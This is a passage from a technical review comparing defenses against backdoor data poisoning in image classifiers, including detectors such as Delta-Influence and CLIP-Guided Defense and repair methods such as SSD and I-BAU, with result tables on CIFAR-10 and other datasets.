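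Accuracy improved against Blend and fell against the other three attacks, for an average loss of 0.4 points. The table gives one figure per setting and no spread across repeated runs, so a difference of less than a point, such as the gain against Blend, could be noise.

The extra time is easier to judge. The final training takes about 25 of HARVEY's 57 minutes on CIFAR-10. If it took six times as long, the whole defense would need about three hours. Zhao and Wressnegger conclude that the improvement isn't worth the time, and for CIFAR-10 that seems right.

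In this experiment the defender trains a new model either way. The next comparison includes methods that change the backdoored model itself.

### Tracing the poison from one bad prediction

The detector in *Delta-Influence* (Wenjie Li, Jiawei Li and colleagues, 2024) is for a defender whose model has already misclassified at least one input because of the poison. It traces that error back to the training samples responsible.

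The tool for this is an influence function, an estimate of how much each training sample affected the model's behaviour on one test input. In its standard form, up to a choice of sign, it is

I(*z*, *z′*) = ∇ℓ(*z′*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*)

Here *z* is a training sample, *z′* is the test input paired with the wrong label, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A large positive value means training on *z* pushed the model toward the wrong answer on *z′*. H is far too large to invert exactly for a neural network, so the defender uses an approximation called EK-FAC.

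These influence scores are a poor detector by themselves. Under a patch attack on CIFAR-10, flagging high-influence samples gave 67.1% recall but only 2.8% precision. If the model misclassifies a patched truck as a bird, clean bird images can also score highly, because training on them also made the model more likely to predict "bird".

Delta-Influence therefore computes the scores twice, the second time after altering the test image and its label. The alteration breaks the connection between the test input and the poisoned samples, so their influence drops sharply, while the influence of clean samples changes much less. The defender flags the samples with large drops. In the same patch attack, recall rose to 99.1% and precision to 17.6%. Changing only the label gave nearly the same recall (97.5%) but a precision of 4.0%, so altering the image mainly reduces false alarms.

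A precision of 17.6% is still low. The CIFAR-10 data contained only 500 poisoned images. The published percentages imply that the detector flagged between 2,800 and 3,800 images, depending on the attack, and more than four fifths of those were clean.

### Five ways to remove one flagged set

Wenjie Li and colleagues gave the flagged set to five removal methods:

- Exact unlearning, which here means filtering and retraining.
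- Catastrophic forgetting, which continues training the existing model on the samples that passed the filter. The name refers to a network's tendency to lose what it no longer practices.
- SCRUB, which raises the model's loss on the flagged samples while holding its behaviour steady on the rest.
- SSD, which shrinks the weights that matter much more for the flagged samples than for the other data.
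- BadT, which trains the model to imitate an untrained network on the flagged samples and its old self elsewhere.

They tested the methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against three attacks and counted a removal as successful if the attack then worked less than 5% of the time. Retraining succeeded in all six cases with little loss of accuracy. Continued training removed the poison about as well and kept accuracy high. SCRUB and SSD removed the poison but damaged the model, and BadT failed to remove it reliably. Accuracy appears only in a bar chart, so the exact damage is hard to state. The text's descriptions of the damage from SCRUB range from "significant" to "minor".

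The low precision explains most of this. When a defender retrains, each wrongly flagged image means losing one training example out of 50,000. SCRUB instead trains the model to get that image wrong, and more than four fifths of the flagged images were wrongly flagged. Like retraining, continued training is safe because it doesn't use the flagged images.

A further experiment supports this explanation. Wenjie Li and colleagues applied SCRUB to the sets flagged by four other detectors. With three of them, this removed the backdoor but left a model no better than an untrained network. Those three detectors had a precision below 4% in every test, so almost all the images SCRUB unlearned were clean. Retraining on the images the same detectors did not flag also reduced accuracy, but it produced a working model.

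The success of continued training is more surprising, because similar steps had failed in the experiments on ABL and D-BR. The detector may explain part of the difference from the ABL result, since Delta-Influence caught at least 97% of the poison in both trigger attacks and left very little in the data for continued training. The length of training and the learning rate probably matter too. Clean images never activate the backdoor, so training on them briefly at a low learning rate does little to remove it.

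On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger photographs, continued training gave notably higher clean accuracy than retraining, though its attack success rate was also slightly higher. This is the clearest case in either set of experiments of a chain beating filter-and-retrain with the same detector. The gain may have nothing to do with backdoors, since more training might have helped any model. The continued model had extra training on top of its original training, whereas the retrained model started from scratch and reached only about 80% accuracy. Training the retrained model for the same total time, or giving the same extra training to an identical model that was never poisoned, would show how much of the gain comes from the chain.

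Improving the detector brought a larger gain that is easier to interpret. Under the patch attack on Imagenette, retraining gave 68.7% accuracy after plain EK-FAC detection and 79.7% after Delta-Influence. Both detectors found at least 99% of the poison, but EK-FAC flagged about 3.5 clean images for each poisoned one, while Delta-Influence flagged about one. Giving Delta-Influence five misclassified test images instead of one raised its precision from 49.0% to 66.7%, but raised accuracy after retraining by only another 0.3 points.

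The 2024 paper had "Unlearning Poisons" in its subtitle. The journal version, *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), changed this to "Identifying Poisons", and its abstract gives retraining as its example of how to remove the flagged samples. The change fits the results, since the contribution is mostly the detector.

### Removing a fifth of the poison can be enough

One of the three attacks, Witches' Brew, isn't strictly a backdoor, because it has no trigger. The attacker makes faint changes to correctly labeled training images so that the model misclassifies one particular test image. On CIFAR-10, Delta-Influence found only 19.4% of these poisoned images, but retraining without the ones it found stopped the attack.

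Wenjie Li and colleagues then did the reverse. They put the detected images back, removed all the poisoned images that the detector had missed, and retrained:

| Dataset and removed set | Share of the poison removed | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, flagged images | 19.4% | 0% | 91.03% |
| CIFAR-10, missed poison | 80.6% | 100% | 92.23% |
| CIFAR-100, flagged images | 62.4% | 0% | 71.92% |
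| CIFAR-100, missed poison | 37.6% | 100% | 72.79% |

Fewer than 100 of the 500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10 evidently made the attack succeed, and the detector had found them. So recall can make a filter look worse than it is, at least for an attack on a single image. This does not apply to trigger attacks, where any large enough set of poisoned images that the filter misses can plant the backdoor again.

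The 0% and 100% figures rest on very few outcomes, because each averages three runs and each trained model either misclassifies the one test image or doesn't. Also, the flagged set in one arm contained about 2,800 clean CIFAR-10 images as well as the poison, while the other arm removed only the poison. Some of those clean images may have helped the attack, perhaps because they resembled the test image.

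That difference does show roughly how much accuracy false alarms lose. Accuracy was 1.2 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 points lower on CIFAR-100 when the clean images were missing. A second stage that made perfect use of them could have recovered about that much.

### Whole methods side by side

Zhao and Wressnegger also compared HARVEY with ABL, DBD and D-ST under six attacks. Besides CIFAR-10 they used Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 small training photographs in 200 classes. Each cell gives average clean accuracy, then average ASR:

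| Defense | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | CIFAR-10, smaller network | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% / 100.0% | 89.8% / 99.5% | 57.0% / 99.9% |
| ABL | 88.6% / 11.9% | 82.8% / 5.5% | 47.2% / 16.9% |
| DBD | 91.8% / 68.8% | 69.3% / 39.3% | 51.3% / 100.0% |
| D-ST | 92.5% / 29.6% | 87.3% / 82.9% | 56.1% / 20.7% |
| HARVEY | 93.5% / 0.8% | 88.9% / 1.2% | 57.1% / 0.1% |

These averages come from the results for the individual attacks. The averages printed in the paper for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 do not match those results. For example, the printed ASR is 73.0% for DBD and 25.5% for D-ST, and the printed worst accuracy for D-ST (86.51%) does not appear under any of the six attacks. Perhaps the summary lines date from an earlier set of runs. The order of the defenses by ASR is the same with both sets of averages.

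HARVEY has both the highest accuracy and the lowest ASR in every column. This doesn't show that plain retraining beats unlearning and semi-supervised learning, because the defenses started from different flagged samples. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, average recall was 99.7% for HARVEY, 85.2% for D-ST and 60.2% for DBD. On Tiny-ImageNet, DBD's recall was 1.4%, and no training method could be expected to make up for missing that much poison. The half of the data that DBD treated as credible contained nearly all the poison, at about twice the original concentration under most attacks, and DBD then trained on those labels.

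D-ST also did better when its detector found more of the poison. It found 99.98% against the patch attack, where the ASR was 0.01%, but only 23.62% against WaNet, where the ASR was 99.72%. Zhao and Wressnegger changed the loss that DBD uses for sorting to reverse cross-entropy and kept the rest of the method, including the final stage. This lowered the ASR for some attacks, in one case from 83% to 53%.

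The reruns are also open to doubt. D-ST is supposed to pass only 10,000 CIFAR-10 images as clean, but the recall and precision reported for one attack imply about 44,000. Either the detector ran with different settings or the table measures something else. Tuning was also uneven. ABL used the best of six loss thresholds, which a real defender could not choose without knowing the attack, while DBD ran with its default settings.

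ABL is the most informative rival because it deliberately flags only 1% of the data and relies on unlearning for the rest. Its average ASR on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 was 11.9%, but would be about 3% without WaNet. Against WaNet on German traffic signs, its ASR was 5.56% with the smaller network and 99.92% with ResNet18. ABL's accuracy was about five points below HARVEY's on CIFAR-10 and ten points below on Tiny-ImageNet, so retraining produced a better model even where unlearning worked.

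A simple experiment would give HARVEY's flagged set to ABL's unlearning step or D-BR's alternation and compare the result with HARVEY's own retraining. The whole-method table contains no such run.

Other papers leave the same question open. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani, 2025) proposes a detector that trains a very small network to pick up the trigger, reconstructs the trigger from the pixels that matter most and vary least, and then searches the dataset for it. In the last step, the defender can either train a new model or fine-tune the poisoned one. The paper reports results only for detection, so it doesn't show which option works better.

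Their comparison also shows why a detection score is a bad way to rank a chain. They averaged the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, over 80 experiments and got 78.7% for their own detector and 62.5% for ABL. At its usual setting, ABL flags too few images to score above about 18% here, so it must have flagged far more in these tests. But ABL is designed to need only a small share of the poisoned images, and the F1 score doesn't measure how well it repairs the model with them.

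### What retraining costs

Zhao and Wressnegger timed all the defenses on the same type of graphics card. In hours:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | ABL | HARVEY | D-ST | DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.76 | 19.25 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 3.19 | 3.48 | 5.68 | 10.59 | 114.13 |

By these figures, HARVEY takes over 60% longer than ABL, although their text describes it as slightly faster. ABL takes less than 10% longer than ordinary training, so it is the fastest choice for a defender who has not trained a model yet. A defender who already has a backdoored model gains less from ABL, because it changes training from the first epoch and therefore requires retraining from scratch.

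DBD and D-ST take longer than HARVEY, even though HARVEY trains several models, because learning features with few or no labels is slow. DBD does this for 1,000 epochs. A second stage therefore doesn't always save time over retraining, and in these tests DBD and D-ST also give worse results than HARVEY.

Repairing the existing model can take much less computation than retraining. Twenty epochs of D-BR's alternation, ten on each of its two sets, would process 125,000 images. HARVEY's final training processes about 42,000 images 100 times, or more than four million in total. By this count, retraining takes over thirty times as much computation.

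But detection also takes time. On CIFAR-10, HARVEY takes 0.53 hours for detection, about as long as an ordinary training run, and 0.42 hours for the final training. Replacing the final training with an instantaneous repair would reduce the total by only 44%, and the proportion is the same on Tiny-ImageNet. The saving becomes large only if detection is also fast compared with training, for example because the detector can use the backdoored model as it is.

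### When retraining is not an option

A chain needs the training data just as retraining does, so it is mainly useful to a defender who can't do another full training run. Almost any defender could retrain the classifiers in these experiments, which train in minutes or hours. But if a model took weeks to train on thousands of chips, whether anyone fixes it could depend on having a repair that uses a thirtieth of the compute.

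Even when a developer can afford to retrain from scratch, the time it takes can matter. Delta-Influence requires a poisoned input that someone has already seen the model misclassify, and this may well happen while the model is in service. Continuing to train that model on the filtered data could then serve as a temporary fix until the full retraining is done. The CIFAR results suggest this would be reasonable if the detector has found nearly all of the poison.

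Filtering can also remove images that the new model needs. In their clean-label attack on Tiny-ImageNet, Zhao and Wressnegger poisoned all 500 training images of the target class. HARVEY flagged 99% of them, which leaves about five images for learning that class. Overall accuracy was 57.37%, almost the same as without a defense (57.43%), but the dataset has 200 classes, so losing one completely would lower overall accuracy by at most half a point. They don't report accuracy for the target class separately. The discarded images were correctly labeled pictures with a trigger added, so a second stage that could learn from the pictures and ignore the trigger would have an advantage over retraining here.

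## Does the chain beat repairing the model without detection?

Detecting poisoned samples and then repairing the model does not reliably beat repair alone. Chains have beaten repair alone in the papers that proposed them, but they had far more data than the repair methods. When another group re-tested two chains, ABL and D-BR, both left a higher average attack success rate (ASR) than three of the four repair methods in the same test. Those repair methods used 2,500 trusted images and no detector. A newer chain, CLIP-Guided Defense (CGD), did much better than all of these methods, but it relies on an outside model that the repair methods did not have.

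The best recent repair methods reduce the average ASR on CIFAR-10 to between 1% and 3% using only trusted images. The D-BR and CGD papers leave these methods out of their comparisons, so it is unclear how much detection would add to them.

### How repair works without a search for poison

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which continues training the backdoored model on the trusted clean images. It often fails. *Enhancing Fine Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2023) suggests this is because the model already fits clean images well, so further training on them changes the weights only slightly. The paper's method, FT-SAM, forces larger changes by training the model to keep its loss low even when its weights are disturbed.

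Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the model to use as a teacher. It then trains the original on the clean images with an extra loss, weighted by a setting β, that penalizes differences between the original's attention maps and the teacher's. These maps show which parts of an image the network responds to most strongly.

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) assumes that the neurons behind a backdoor are unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights. It changes the weights to increase the error on clean images as much as possible, learns which neurons to switch off to keep that error low, and removes them.

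I-BAU searches for a substitute for the trigger. It solves

min over θ, max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of the average of ℓ( *f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y* )

where θ is the model's weights and δ is a single small pattern added to every clean image. The inner step finds the most damaging pattern, and the outer step trains the model to ignore it. A trigger is a pattern of this kind, so a model that resists all of them should resist the trigger too.

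Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) narrows this search to altered images that the original model and the model under repair both assign to the same wrong class, since such images are likely to exploit the backdoor. It then trains the model under repair to classify them correctly, or at least differently from the original.

### A strong recent method

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, estimate what the trigger does inside the network without reconstructing the trigger itself. For each class *k*, they calculate the smallest shift *s* in the model's features that would make it classify every trusted image as *k*:

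minimize ½‖*s*‖² subject to ( *w*ₖ − *w*ⱼ )ᵀ( *h(x)* + *s* ) ≥ 0 for every image *x* and every other class *j*

Here *h(x)* is the image's features just before the final layer, and *w*ₖ is the final layer's weights for class *k*. The problem is convex, so standard software can solve it exactly.

Backdoor training brings the boundary of the target class closer to the clean images, so the shift in features that moves clean images into that class should be unusually short. Iwahana and colleagues measure how many standard deviations the length of each class's shift is from the average. Under six attacks on CIFAR-10, the target class was between 2.35 and 2.92 standard deviations below average, and no other class was more than 0.55 below. They then fine-tune the model to label each clean image correctly, both with and without the target class's shift added to the image's features.

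With 2,500 trusted images, the new method reduced the average ASR on CIFAR-10 from 99.7% to 2.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.2%. FT-SAM did slightly better on both measures (2.0% and 92.9%), and SAU had the lowest ASR (1.1%) but reduced accuracy to 90.0%. On German traffic signs, the average ASR was 34.1% for FT-SAM, 2.4% for the new method and 0.1% for SAU.

### D-BR and ABL against older methods

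Chen and colleagues compared D-BR, which alternates between unlearning flagged images and relearning presumed clean ones, with methods available in 2022. Besides fine-tuning, ANP and NAD, they included MCR, which uses clean images to find a path between two sets of weights and picks a safer model along it. These are the ASRs on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Fine-tuning | ANP | NAD | MCR | ABL | D-BR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
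| BadNets (patch) | 66.8% | 10.5% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| BadNets, each class sent to the next | 5.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 78.2% | 0.6% |
| Trojan (patch) | 100.0% | 0.8% | 5.0% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Blend, strip pattern | 93.5% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 18.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Blend, Hello Kitty | 99.3% | 0.0% | 29.0% | 7.5% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| SIG (clean-label wave) | 99.9% | 76.3% | 64.7% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 0.2% |
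| Clean-label patch | 77.4% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 72.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Average clean accuracy | 90.1% | 84.9% | 83.7% | 92.9% | 80.2% | 92.4% |

D-BR was the only method that worked against every attack, and it kept accuracy almost at the undefended level of 92.5%. ANP removed both blended backdoors just as completely, but accuracy fell by about four points with one and nearly nine with the other. On CIFAR-100, MCR was slightly more accurate than D-BR (73.8% against 73.4%) and failed only against the Hello Kitty attack, where the ASR was 20.6%.

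The repair methods had 500 trusted images, a fifth of the usual number. D-BR had no trusted images, but its detector supplied 10,000 presumed clean images and 2,500 presumed poisoned ones. If the detector was as precise as Chen and colleagues report, D-BR trained on twenty times as many clean images as the repair methods did. That difference may explain some of its advantage in accuracy.

### Which triggers are hard to remove?

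The usual expectation is that patches are easy to remove, while blended and warped triggers are hard. Later tests support this only in part. *BackdoorBench*, which now covers 20 attacks and 32 defenses in 11,492 pairings, also provides code that other groups use to run rival methods. Yu (2026), in *InstantForget*, used it to run four repair methods on the same backdoored CIFAR-10 models, with 10% of the training data poisoned. The table gives the average ASR over three runs:

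| Method | BadNets | Blend | WaNet (warping) | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 20.7% | 41.1% | 62.1% | 9.9% |
| I-BAU | 25.9% | 58.1% | 82.4% | 63.3% |
| NAD | 10.4% | 17.1% | 94.7% | 9.9% |
| NPD (adds a trained filtering layer) | 62.9% | 12.7% | 46.5% | 24.1% |

No method handled all four triggers, and NAD failed almost completely against WaNet. Three of the figures are within half a point of 10%, which is what a model without a backdoor would score if the software counted images of the target class. NAD may therefore have removed the BadNets and SIG backdoors entirely. However, Yu defines the attack success rate as excluding those images, and models trained on clean data scored only 0.7% on the BadNets trigger and 0.2% on SIG.

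Results also varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. For NPD against WaNet, the standard deviation was as large as the average, so NPD probably worked in some runs and failed in others. Yu had also planned to include ANP, FT-SAM and SAU, but ANP failed with an error and the other two produced no usable results. The comparison is therefore missing two of the strongest repair methods.

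Other groups found WaNet easy to remove. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* reports an ASR on CIFAR-10 of 1.3% after I-BAU and 10.9% after NAD. Its poisoning rate was 1% instead of 10%, which may explain part of the difference. The attack may also differ, because some versions of WaNet let the attacker control the training and others only poison the data.

Patch triggers aren't always easy to remove either. In Iwahana and colleagues' tests on traffic signs, five of the eight rival methods left the BadNets ASR at 100%. Plain fine-tuning consistently fails against blended triggers, but results for stronger methods vary. Against Blend on CIFAR-10, FT-SAM left an ASR of 4.5% in Iwahana and colleagues' tests and 49.7% in Amula and colleagues' tests. *TARE* reports worse results for older methods. Across four harder attacks, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD removed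 the backdoor in only one of 69 poisoned test cells.

Part of the backdoor may also remain even when the ASR is low. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) tested CIFAR-10 models repaired with NAD or the newer BAN. The original trigger's ASR was below 12% in seven of eight cases, but alternative triggers still succeeded between 63% and 87% of the time. A thorough search can find patterns that fool ordinary models too, so these figures need to be compared with results from the same model trained without poisoned data. A chain that unlearns images with the original trigger could also leave alternative triggers working.

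### CLIP-Guided Defense

CGD, introduced in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appears to be the strongest case for chaining detection and repair. It starts with a backdoored model, its training data and CLIP, a public model trained on 400 million captioned images. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with the class names.

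The detector gives each training sample two scores:

S_CLIP = −log *p*_CLIP(*y|x*)

S_model = −log *p*_model(*y|x*)

Both scores are cross-entropy losses, which the paper calls entropy scores. They measure how badly the sample's label fits a model's prediction. The second comes from the suspect model after five epochs of training.

Each score catches a different kind of poison. If an image of a truck with a trigger patch is labeled "bird", CLIP still classifies it as a truck, so S_CLIP is high. In a clean-label attack, the image really does show a bird, so CLIP's prediction matches the label. But the suspect model learns the trigger early and becomes unusually confident, so S_model is low.

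The defender ranks the samples on each score from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest) and divides them as follows:

- Presumed clean: a CLIP rank of at most 0.8 and a model rank of at least 0.2.
- Presumed poisoned: a CLIP rank above 0.9 or a model rank below 0.1.
- Unused: everything else.

On CIFAR-10, the presumed poisoned set must contain between 5,000 and 10,000 images. At a 5% poisoning rate, only 2,500 images are poisoned, so the detector's precision cannot exceed 50%.

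The repair stage then fine-tunes the model with three losses:

L = L_relearn + 0.025 · L_unlearn + 0.0005 · L_guide

The relearning loss on the presumed clean set and the unlearning loss on the presumed poisoned set work as in D-BR. The guidance loss, also on the presumed poisoned set, measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from CLIP's. For the patched truck, unlearning only pushes the model away from "bird", whereas guidance pushes it toward "truck".

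Binyan Xu and colleagues tested CGD on CIFAR-10 against eleven attacks in four groups. The "dynamic" group contains warped, nearly invisible and image-specific triggers, and "clean-image" attacks change only labels. They also ran ABL and D-BR, and gave four repair methods 2,500 trusted images. In this table of ASRs, each group counts equally toward the averages:

| Defense | Patch and blend | Dynamic | Clean-label | Clean-image | Average ASR | Clean accuracy |
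|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 2.8% | 67.0% | 2.7% | 99.8% | 43.0% | 87.3% |
| D-BR | 0.8% | 58.4% | 49.9% | 61.1% | 42.5% | 87.1% |
| Fine-pruning | 21.7% | 30.9% | 58.0% | 17.7% | 32.1% | 92.4% |
| MCR | 51.1% | 47.9% | 82.5% | 38.5% | 55.0% | 87.9% |
| I-BAU | 16.5% | 30.3% | 16.0% | 6.6% | 17.3% | 88.7% |
| ANP | 21.4% | 1.1% | 24.9% | 0.3% | 11.9% | 86.0% |
| CGD | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 93.1% |

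ABL and D-BR beat repair alone on patches and blended triggers but did much worse on dynamic and clean-image attacks. Chen and colleagues left WaNet and similar attacks out of D-BR's original tests because those attacks require control of training. D-BR also did worse on SIG, which was in those tests, leaving it with a 49.6% success rate instead of 0.2%.

The re-test may have run D-BR with different settings. D-BR's repair stage took 3,900 seconds, almost four times as long as training the original model and far longer than the original D-BR procedure should need. CGD took 158 seconds for both stages.

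### How much of CGD's success comes from CLIP?

Binyan Xu and colleagues also ran the repair stage with different combinations of losses:

| Losses used | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 88.1% | 93.8% |
| Relearning | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| CLIP guidance | 34.1% | 33.3% |
| Unlearning and relearning | 93.0% | 53.5% |
| Relearning and CLIP guidance | 92.9% | 13.5% |
| All three | 93.1% | 0.1% |

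Unlearning and relearning together are essentially D-BR's repair stage, and here more than half of the attacks' success remained after them. Adding CLIP's guidance removed nearly all of what remained. Adding unlearning to relearning and guidance helped less, reducing attack success from 13.5% to 0.1%. Guidance therefore contributes more than unlearning, though the best result required both.

The ablation probably understates how well unlearning works. Unlearning alone reduced the ASR in D-BR's experiments, where almost all the flagged samples were poisoned. In CGD, at least half of the flagged samples are usually clean. The weight of 0.025 also suits a combination of losses, so if the ablation kept that weight when unlearning ran alone, the model may hardly have changed.

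All six versions also use CLIP to sort the data, so even the 53.5% result depends on an outside model. One control would be to apply relearning and CLIP guidance to randomly chosen images, without a detector. If that also gave an ASR near zero, the detection stage would be unnecessary. Another useful control would be to train a new model on the presumed clean set.

CLIP gives a defender a large advantage on CIFAR-10 because it classifies 89.8% of the images correctly without seeing any of the training data. The defender already has a separate classifier only a few percentage points less accurate than the one under repair. In a test on 17 datasets, CLIP was more accurate than an ordinary trained network on five, including photographs of food and cars, so a defender could use CLIP for those tasks instead.

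But CGD does more than copy CLIP's answers. When Binyan Xu and colleagues added noise to CLIP's output until its accuracy was 11.6% on CIFAR-100 and 7.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, the ASR stayed at or below 5%. Those accuracies are still well above chance (1% and 0.5%). On photographs of house numbers, where CLIP got 13.4% right and chance is 10%, the defense failed against the dynamic attack BPP, which still succeeded every time. The blended attack's ASR fell to 0.1% on the same photographs, because the suspect model's own score was enough to detect it without CLIP.

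### What each side had to work with

In both papers, the chain and the repair methods started with very different resources. On CIFAR-10 these were:

| Defense | Poisoned training data | Trusted clean images | Outside model |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BR | All 50,000 images | None | None |
| Repair methods in the D-BR paper | None | 500 | None |
| CGD | All 50,000 images | None | CLIP |
| Repair methods in the CGD paper | None | 2,500 | None |

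These comparisons can still help a defender choose between complete defenses, depending on which of these resources they have. Repair methods can use outside models too. For example, Amula and colleagues' method can use DINO, a large image model, to better estimate how classes relate.

One experiment in the CGD paper comes closer to isolating the effect of detection. Binyan Xu and colleagues kept the four repair methods but replaced the trusted images with CGD's presumed clean set. For patch and blended attacks, MCR's ASR fell from 51.1% to 1.4%, while I-BAU's rose from 16.5% to 25.7%. For dynamic attacks, I-BAU's ASR fell from 30.3% to 6.2%. ANP and fine-pruning improved by only a few points in either group of attacks.

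So detection can replace trusted images, and some repair methods work better with the presumed clean set than with trusted images. But that improvement may come entirely from having more images, since the presumed clean set contained about 70% of the training data, or roughly 35,000 images, against 2,500 trusted ones. Running the same methods on 2,500 images drawn from the presumed clean set would show whether it does, and whether a little leftover poison does any harm.

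Tuning can matter as much as data. *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), which introduced NAD, used a different β for each attack, although a real defender does not know the attack. Gao and colleagues searched for the best β when they compared NAD with their own method. In one search, a β of 500 reduced the ASR of a patch attack to 0.2% and kept accuracy at 97.1%, but a blended attack still succeeded 99.9% of the time. Raising β to 7,500 stopped the blended attack but left accuracy at 55.7%. The same value reduced accuracy to 5.7% on the model with the patch backdoor.

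Abad and colleagues avoided this problem by running every defense with its default settings, which they admit probably understates how well some of them work. On CIFAR-100, NAD kept accuracy between 62% and 65% and left an average ASR between 20% and 33%, depending on how much data was poisoned. I-BAU's ASR was about 25%, but its accuracy was only about 39%. ABL's accuracy fell from 70.0% with 0.5% of the data poisoned to 17.9% with 20% poisoned.

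Most published comparisons would not reveal problems that appear only on larger datasets. Abad and colleagues found that 73% of defenses had been tested only on CIFAR-10 or the even simpler MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When they tested defenses on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, NAD, I-BAU and ABL all lost most of their accuracy. Only Meta-Sift, which selects clean data before training and does not repair the model, kept accuracy high (about 71%) and the ASR below 1%. On CIFAR-100, however, its accuracy was about 12%.

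## What happens to the repair when the detector makes mistakes?

A detector can miss poisoned samples or flag clean ones, and how much harm each mistake does depends on the defense. If the defender filters the data and retrains, the new model can learn the backdoor again from the poisoned samples that remain. Some repair methods still remove the backdoor when the detector has found only a tenth of the poisoned samples. Discarding clean samples flagged by mistake does little harm, but unlearning them can badly damage the model.

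A repair stage can therefore make up for poisoned samples that the detector misses, at least when the attack uses a simple trigger. But if the repair stage gets its samples from the detector, it depends on the detector and has no samples to use when the detector finds nothing.

### Missed poison

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied a defender who has identified only some of the poisoned samples. They imagine a developer who can't check all of a web-scale dataset but can carefully inspect a random part of it, so the poisoned samples found are representative of the rest. They use the term "corrective unlearning" for repairing the model with only these samples.

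Most earlier work on unlearning was about privacy. When people ask a company to delete their records, the company knows exactly which ones to remove. Retraining without those records gives the ideal result, and unlearning methods try to approximate it with less computation. If a detector misses some of the poisoned samples, retraining on the remaining data is no longer ideal, and neither is a method that approximates it.

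Goel and colleagues put a tiny patch of white pixels on 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and labeled all 500 as class zero. To simulate partial detection, they gave each method between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images, chosen at random, and measured how often the resulting model correctly classified test images with the patch. This measure is stricter than the ASR, because a model that classifies a patched truck as a dog avoids the attacker's label but is still wrong.

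Retraining from scratch didn't help at all when less than 80% of the poisoned images were identified. That fits the earlier figure of about 75 images for a successful patch attack, since finding 80% of the 500 poisoned images leaves 100 in the data. The number left probably matters more than the share found. Goel and colleagues describe similar trends with 100 and 1,000 poisoned images, but they report the failure below 80% only for 500 and 1,000. With 100, finding 80% would leave 20, which is well under 75.

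Continuing to train the old model on the remaining data also did badly, as did SCRUB, because both methods train on data that still contains poison. BadT failed because it pushes the model toward random answers on the known poisoned samples instead of correct ones.

SSD, which shrinks selected weights, was the exception: it removed the backdoor with only 10% of the poison identified, or 50 images. It took less than two minutes, compared with 50 minutes for retraining. But clean accuracy fell by an average of 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, while the other methods hardly changed it. SSD is also very sensitive to its settings. Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations for each result and kept the best, judging by validation accuracy and by how many of the known poisoned images changed class, both of which a real defender could measure.

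### Why a few known samples can be enough

Retraining just leaves out the known poisoned samples, but a repair method can use them to locate the backdoor in the model. If all the poisoned images share a trigger, the method may locate it almost as well with 50 of them as with 500. ABL's unlearning step works for the same reason.

SSD estimates how important each weight is for the known poisoned samples (*F*ᵢ) and for the training data as a whole (*D*ᵢ). If *F*ᵢ is larger than *D*ᵢ by more than a chosen factor, the method multiplies the weight by

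β = min( λ*D*ᵢ / *F*ᵢ , 1 )

where λ controls the strength. With λ = 1, a weight that is 800 times as important for the poison as for the data overall shrinks to 1/800 of its value. Goel and colleagues did find a few weights with ratios around 800 in their backdoored model.

*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024), from the team that created SSD, explains why missed poison has little effect on this calculation. *D*ᵢ is an average over the whole training set, and a few hundred poisoned images among 50,000 barely change it. SSD also involves no further training, so the missed images cannot plant the trigger again.

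The approach depends on the samples having something in common. As a comparison, Goel and colleagues swapped the labels on half of the cats and half of the dogs. SSD did not improve the model, however many of the mislabeled images it received, and no weight had a ratio above 200. A model has to memorize such errors one by one, so forgetting one mislabeled cat does little to correct the others.

The comparison with retraining is a little unfair because, if 50 known images reveal the trigger, the defender could search the dataset for similar images, remove those too, and then retrain. Goel and colleagues warn that this may be impossible when the known set is small and the change to the images is hard to detect, but a white patch in a fixed corner is easy to search for.

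A defender could even use the repaired model to search for poisoned images. After SSD, the model predicted the true labels of most poisoned training images, so the defender could look for images whose predicted label differs from their training label. The defender would then repair the model before the final round of detection and retrain last.

### Potion and later methods

In *Potion*, Schoepf and colleagues modify SSD to try to keep its tolerance of missed poison without the loss of accuracy. They estimate each weight's importance with a formula that produces fewer extreme values, so the method shrinks fewer weights by mistake, and they automate the choice of the threshold.

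The automatic search starts with a threshold so high that almost no weights change, then lowers it step by step. It stops when the model gives the known poisoned images their poisoned labels only 20% as often as it did at the start. The cutoff is above zero because about a tenth of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images belonged to the target class to begin with. The "poisoned" label is correct for these images, so a model that stopped giving it to them would be damaged.

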